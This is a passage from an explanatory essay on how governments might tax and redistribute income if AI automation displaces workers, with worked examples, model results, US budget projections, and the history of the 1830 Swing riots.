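Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while workers' income falls from 60 to 50. Restoring workers' old purchasing power takes a transfer of 10, or 1% of output. Restoring their old 60% share takes a transfer of 550, or 55% of output. Owners receive 950 before tax, so they would give up about 1% of their income to restore workers' purchasing power and about 58% to restore workers' share.

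The 1% figure assumes that growth is enormous, relative prices stay the same and losses fall evenly on all workers. The table below relaxes these assumptions. In the last three rows, 100 workers start out earning the same amount, then 80 lose all their income and the other 20 earn a total of 50.

| | Transfer that restores old purchasing power | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
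| Output reaches only 120 | 10 | 8% |
| Output reaches 1,000, but workers' basket doubles in price relative to other goods | 70 | 7% |
| Output reaches 1,000 and only the 80 losers get a transfer | 48 | 5% |
| Output reaches 1,000 and all 100 workers get the same transfer | 60 | 6% |
| Output reaches only 120 and only the 80 losers get a transfer | 48 | 40% |

In the last row, owners' income is 70, so a transfer of 48 would take more than two thirds of it unless the 20 lucky workers also paid. Protecting living standards can therefore be very expensive while growth is slow, although it is cheap after a tenfold expansion.

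### A tax that rises before it falls

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how this burden changes as AI improves. In the model, AI can replace some workers, and others build AI. Replaceable workers can earn only what the equivalent AI costs, so their pay falls as AI gets better. The builders' pay rises because AI companies compete with other firms for them.

The next table follows one of the paper's illustrative cases, in which the two groups are equal in size and each has a starting wage of 50. AI productivity is 1 when firms begin to use AI.

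| AI productivity | Output | Replaceable workers' wages | Builders' wages | Tax on builders that keeps the others at 50 | Tax on builders that splits output equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 213 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 505 | 5 | 500 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to protect purchasing power peaks at 25%, when output has grown by only a quarter. It then falls because a smaller share of much larger incomes covers the loss, while the tax needed to preserve equality keeps rising.

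The builders' wages also stand for the income of anyone who owns something scarce that AI production needs, such as chips, energy or land. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so real tax rates would probably have to be higher.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, taxing only the profits of AI companies would not at first raise enough to make up for the wages that replaceable workers lose. When a single company sells AI, its profits match those losses in the simulation only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. The monopolist also keeps AI expensive, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' pay. But monopoly reduces total output, and Jackson and Kanik show that with the right transfers, all workers would be better off under competition. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, by contrast, expensive AI usually lowers displaced workers' real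 wages.

### What faster growth would do to the US budget

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate how AI would affect US federal debt if Congress changed nothing. The official forecast, which leaves out these effects, has debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after 30 years.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
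|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise in proportion | 16% | 39 points lower |
| Only the richest fifth gains | 16% | 49 points lower |
| Only the richest fifth gains, and the number of workers falls by 2% | 16% | 49 points lower |
| Only capital owners in the richest fifth gain, and the number of workers falls by 6% | 35% | 49 points lower |

Growth helps the budget in every scenario, but debt still ends up above today's level. The last scenario has twice the boost to productivity growth but no larger improvement in debt, because the government collects only about 15% of the extra capital income in tax. If the government taxed that income at 25.9%, the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower. This would nearly double the improvement, if investors did not respond by investing less.

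Much of the improvement also comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which accounts for 30 of the 39 points in the scenario where all incomes rise. Retirees' Social Security payments rise only with prices, for example, so they would fall behind workers' incomes. Dynan and colleagues think Congress might not let spending lag like this, since it has historically kept many types of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

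Even if the whole gain were available for transfers, it would not pay for a large universal income. An improvement of 49 points over 30 years is worth roughly 1.6% of GDP a year, ignoring interest. Paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion, or about 15% of GDP.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist gives a much lower figure in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He says that a universal income just large enough to end official US poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP. That is less than $3,000 per person, so it must be a net cost. If someone receives a $15,000 check and pays $15,000 more in tax, the gross cost is $15,000 and the net cost is zero. The net cost is a better measure of how much money moves from some people to others, but the government still has to set taxes high enough to cover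 the gross cost.

### Musk's checks

On April 17, 2026, Elon Musk proposed a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes his claim that this would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make output grow far more than the money supply. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, explains that Musk sees prices as a ratio between goods and dollars. Musk also worries that without such payments, output could grow so fast that prices and demand would collapse.

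The ratio is a reasonable first approximation. If output and the money supply both grow by 10%, the average price need not change. But this limits how much the government can pay for with new money. Suppose people hold money worth half a year's output. If output grows by 10% a year, the government can create new money worth 5% of output each year without raising prices. Funding a universal income that costs 15% of output this way would require growth of 30% a year for as long as the checks continue. Even these figures are optimistic, because ordinary banks also create money when they lend, which reduces how much the government can create without raising prices.

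Taxes would remove the need to create money. Widerquist calls Musk's prediction possible but naive, and expects the government would eventually have to tax wealthier people to restrain their spending. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, does not believe output will grow faster than money and demand, and said that the plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". That seems too strong for a modest income funded by taxes, but it is a fairer objection to a high income that starts before the growth does.

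The checks could push up rents even if average prices stayed stable, because recipients would compete for the same houses and land. Pratyush Rai, who runs the company Merlin AI, raised this objection. The Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?* raises the same problem but treats it as a reason to hold down land prices rather than to reject the checks. Rents would also rise less if the checks mostly replaced lost wages, because tenants' total income would not grow as much.

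Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) rejects the premise of mass unemployment and argues that generous checks would themselves cause joblessness by discouraging people from looking for new work. According to Dynan and colleagues, studies of unconditional payments find modest to moderate reductions in work, but most of those payments were small or made long ago. The objection matters if automation is only partial, because a shortage of nurses or carers could then make care more expensive. It would matter much less if there were permanently too few jobs.

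### Checks, services or shares

Cash lets a family buy what it needs most, but its value depends on prices. In the earlier childcare example, care rose from $11,250 to $16,875 a year. A fixed grant of $11,250 would then cover two thirds of the cost, while a free public place would cover all of it and leave taxpayers to pay the increase. But a family without small children would gain nothing from the free place.

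Dynan and colleagues suggest that free services for everyone, such as preschool and care for older people, might win more support from voters than benefits only for the poor. The government could also hire displaced workers to provide some of this care. They cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a world where machines do almost all paid work, in which 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal cash payment.

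A publicly owned investment fund would give people a share of capital income. Suppose it owns 10% of all capital in the example where output rises from 100 to 1,000. Its income rises from 4 to 95 without any change in tax rates. If it reinvests half to keep its 10% stake, it can still pay out 47.5, which is almost five times what workers need to regain their old purchasing power but far less than they need to regain their 60% share.

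Getting the 10% would be difficult. If the government borrows to buy shares, taxpayers bear the losses when prices fall. If share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI, the fund can expect only an ordinary return. Some legal scholars have proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares, but someone would have to decide which companies count. Politicians might also use the fund to reward favored firms.

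OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a variant called "Universal Basic Compute", in which people would receive a share of computing capacity, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. A fixed amount of computing would lose value as computing got cheaper, but a fixed percentage of the world's capacity would grow with the industry.

Governments could instead put shares into individual accounts. People who control their own accounts can sell in an emergency, but then they lose the income for good. If nobody could earn wages, they might have no way to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel therefore think that, without other redistribution, governments might need to limit how fast people spend their assets. They also suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public, so that small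 savers can earn what large investors do. These changes would help people who already have savings.

### What to tax

Trammell and Patel propose a global capital tax with higher rates for larger fortunes. They expect full automation to make the tax more important and harder to collect, because capital could move between countries more easily.

Owners can already move capital by investing elsewhere, and they could do so faster if machines needed replacing more often. If robots lose 30% of their value a year and an owner stops replacing those in a high-tax country, their total value there halves in two years. Owners could also put factories without workers almost anywhere, perhaps eventually in international waters or outer space, where no country currently collects taxes.

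Other countries can pressure today's tax havens because most are small. Under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help governments monitor each other and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

A consumption tax partly avoids the problem, since it depends on where people spend money rather than where their robots are. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving if its rate stayed constant. If people expected the rate to fall, the rich could delay their spending. Suppose owners in the earlier example save 80% of their income of 950 and spend 190. A tax of about 5% on that spending would raise the 10 that workers need to regain their old purchasing power, but no tax on 190 of spending could raise 550. Consumption taxes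 are therefore much better suited to keeping goods affordable than to achieving equality.

Inheritance taxes may reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. But inheritance taxes bring in money only when people die or give away their wealth, so they are a poor way to replace wages that disappear within a few years.

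Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But a tax on land and other natural resources cannot collect more than their owners earn from them, about 5% of income, so Trammell and Patel conclude that it could not keep inequality in check. It could still do a lot for affordability if output grew enough. With an output of 1,000, the tax could raise up to 50, five times the transfer needed to restore workers' old purchasing power. If output reached only 120, it would raise at most 6 of the 10 they need. The 5% figure leaves out most urban land, so the limit is higher, but taxing urban land would require officials to separate the value of each site from the value of the building on it.

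### Taxing capital or slowing automation

A government could also try to protect workers by slowing automation. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) compares this with a capital tax that pays for a basic income. In the paper's model, machines gradually take over every task, and owners end up with all the income if automation is fast enough.

Let $X$ be the share of national income that the government wants workers to have, and $A$ the return on capital when machines do nearly everything. The return that savers receive is then

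$$A(1-X)\ \text{with the tax}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(1-X)^{1/(1-\sigma)}\ \text{with slower automation},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It lies between 0 and 1, so savers always receive more with the tax. They invest more as a result, and the economy grows faster.

For example, if $A$ is 20%, $X$ is 20% and $\sigma$ is 0.5, savers receive 16% with the tax and 12.8% with slower automation. With plausible values for depreciation and people's patience, workers' consumption grows by 4.8% a year with the tax, doubling about every 14 years, and by 2.9% a year with slower automation, doubling about every 24 years, even though workers receive a fifth of income in both cases.

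The model assumes that capital cannot move abroad and that the government keeps paying the basic income. An advantage of slower automation is that employers still need workers, who then do not have to rely entirely on those payments. The choice may not be urgent yet, because Bond and Kremens roughly estimate that US automation is currently too slow for owners to end up with all the income.

### Would people still have the power to demand a share?

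Benjamin Jones argues in his AI Frontiers essay that political systems would adjust if full automation left most people without an income. He points to the Swing riots, the 1830 revolt of English farm laborers against threshing machines. Wealthy people felt threatened, and in 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote to more of the middle class.

There is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. Threshing had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) find that 26.1% of parishes with threshing machines had riots, compared with 13.6% of those without. To rule out other explanations, they also use differences in soil, which affected where the machines were profitable, and reach the same conclusion. Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work.

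The riots also helped the reformers win. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, count the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and find that those with more riots nearby shifted further toward pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election. By their lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. Those gains mattered because an earlier vote on reform had passed the House of Commons by only 302 to 301.

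But the rioters themselves got very little. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Both main parties supported the repression. The Reform Act gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to some larger tenants in the countryside, but not to farm laborers. In 1834, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harder to get. Laborers may have benefited later from cheaper bread, since Aidt and Franck suggest that the Reform Act helped bring about the repeal of the Corn Laws, but the repeal came in 1846, sixteen years after the riots.

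People without work under full automation could be in a weaker position than the farm laborers of 1830, because landowners then still needed people to bring in the harvest and the government needed soldiers to stop the riots. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that robot armies could make revolts much easier to suppress. They also describe the argument that democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power, and that it would not survive if workers lost that power. They disagree with this argument because people could still threaten to cause damage.

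Unrest would at least give owners a reason to share. Voth warns, based on the Swing riots, that unrest becomes much more likely without support for the people who lose most, according to the American Economic Association. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly told billionaires that if they oppose well-designed progressive taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". For owners who receive 950 out of 1,000, giving up 10 would be a cheap way to avoid that. They have less reason to share if suppressing a revolt costs less than 10.

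Democracy might make such threats unnecessary. Retired people already receive large transfers although no employer needs them, and voters protect those payments. But Dynan and colleagues attribute this protection partly to a belief that retirees earned their benefits by working, which people who had never had a job could not claim. On the other hand, Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in a democracy, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and people see inherited fortunes as less deserved than high wages.

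Recent US politics gives little reason to assume that voters will share more just because they can afford to. The median American's real income is more than 50% higher than half a century ago, yet support for higher taxes remains limited. Congress cut taxes in 2017 and cut both taxes and benefits in 2025. Khosla's condition that politics must permit abundance is therefore hard to meet, even when the transfer is small. Some politicians are more willing to redistribute, including a UK minister who has called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*).

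The form of the transfer could affect how long it lasts. Aidt and Franck test a theory that explains why threatened elites extend the vote instead of just offering money, which they could stop paying once the danger had passed. A universal income could be stopped in the same way. Dynan and colleagues expect publicly owned shares to be harder to take away than a tax-funded benefit, since a narrow majority in Congress can change tax rates. But a government that no longer answered to voters could take the shares too.

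Dynan and colleagues warn that owners may become too powerful to tax if governments wait until capital has clearly taken most of the income. That is an argument for acting while most people still have jobs. They suggest starting a small public fund now, or passing a law under which the government begins buying stock once capital's share of income exceeds a set level. A later Congress could repeal that law, but if the threshold were low enough, most voters would still be earning wages when the purchases began.
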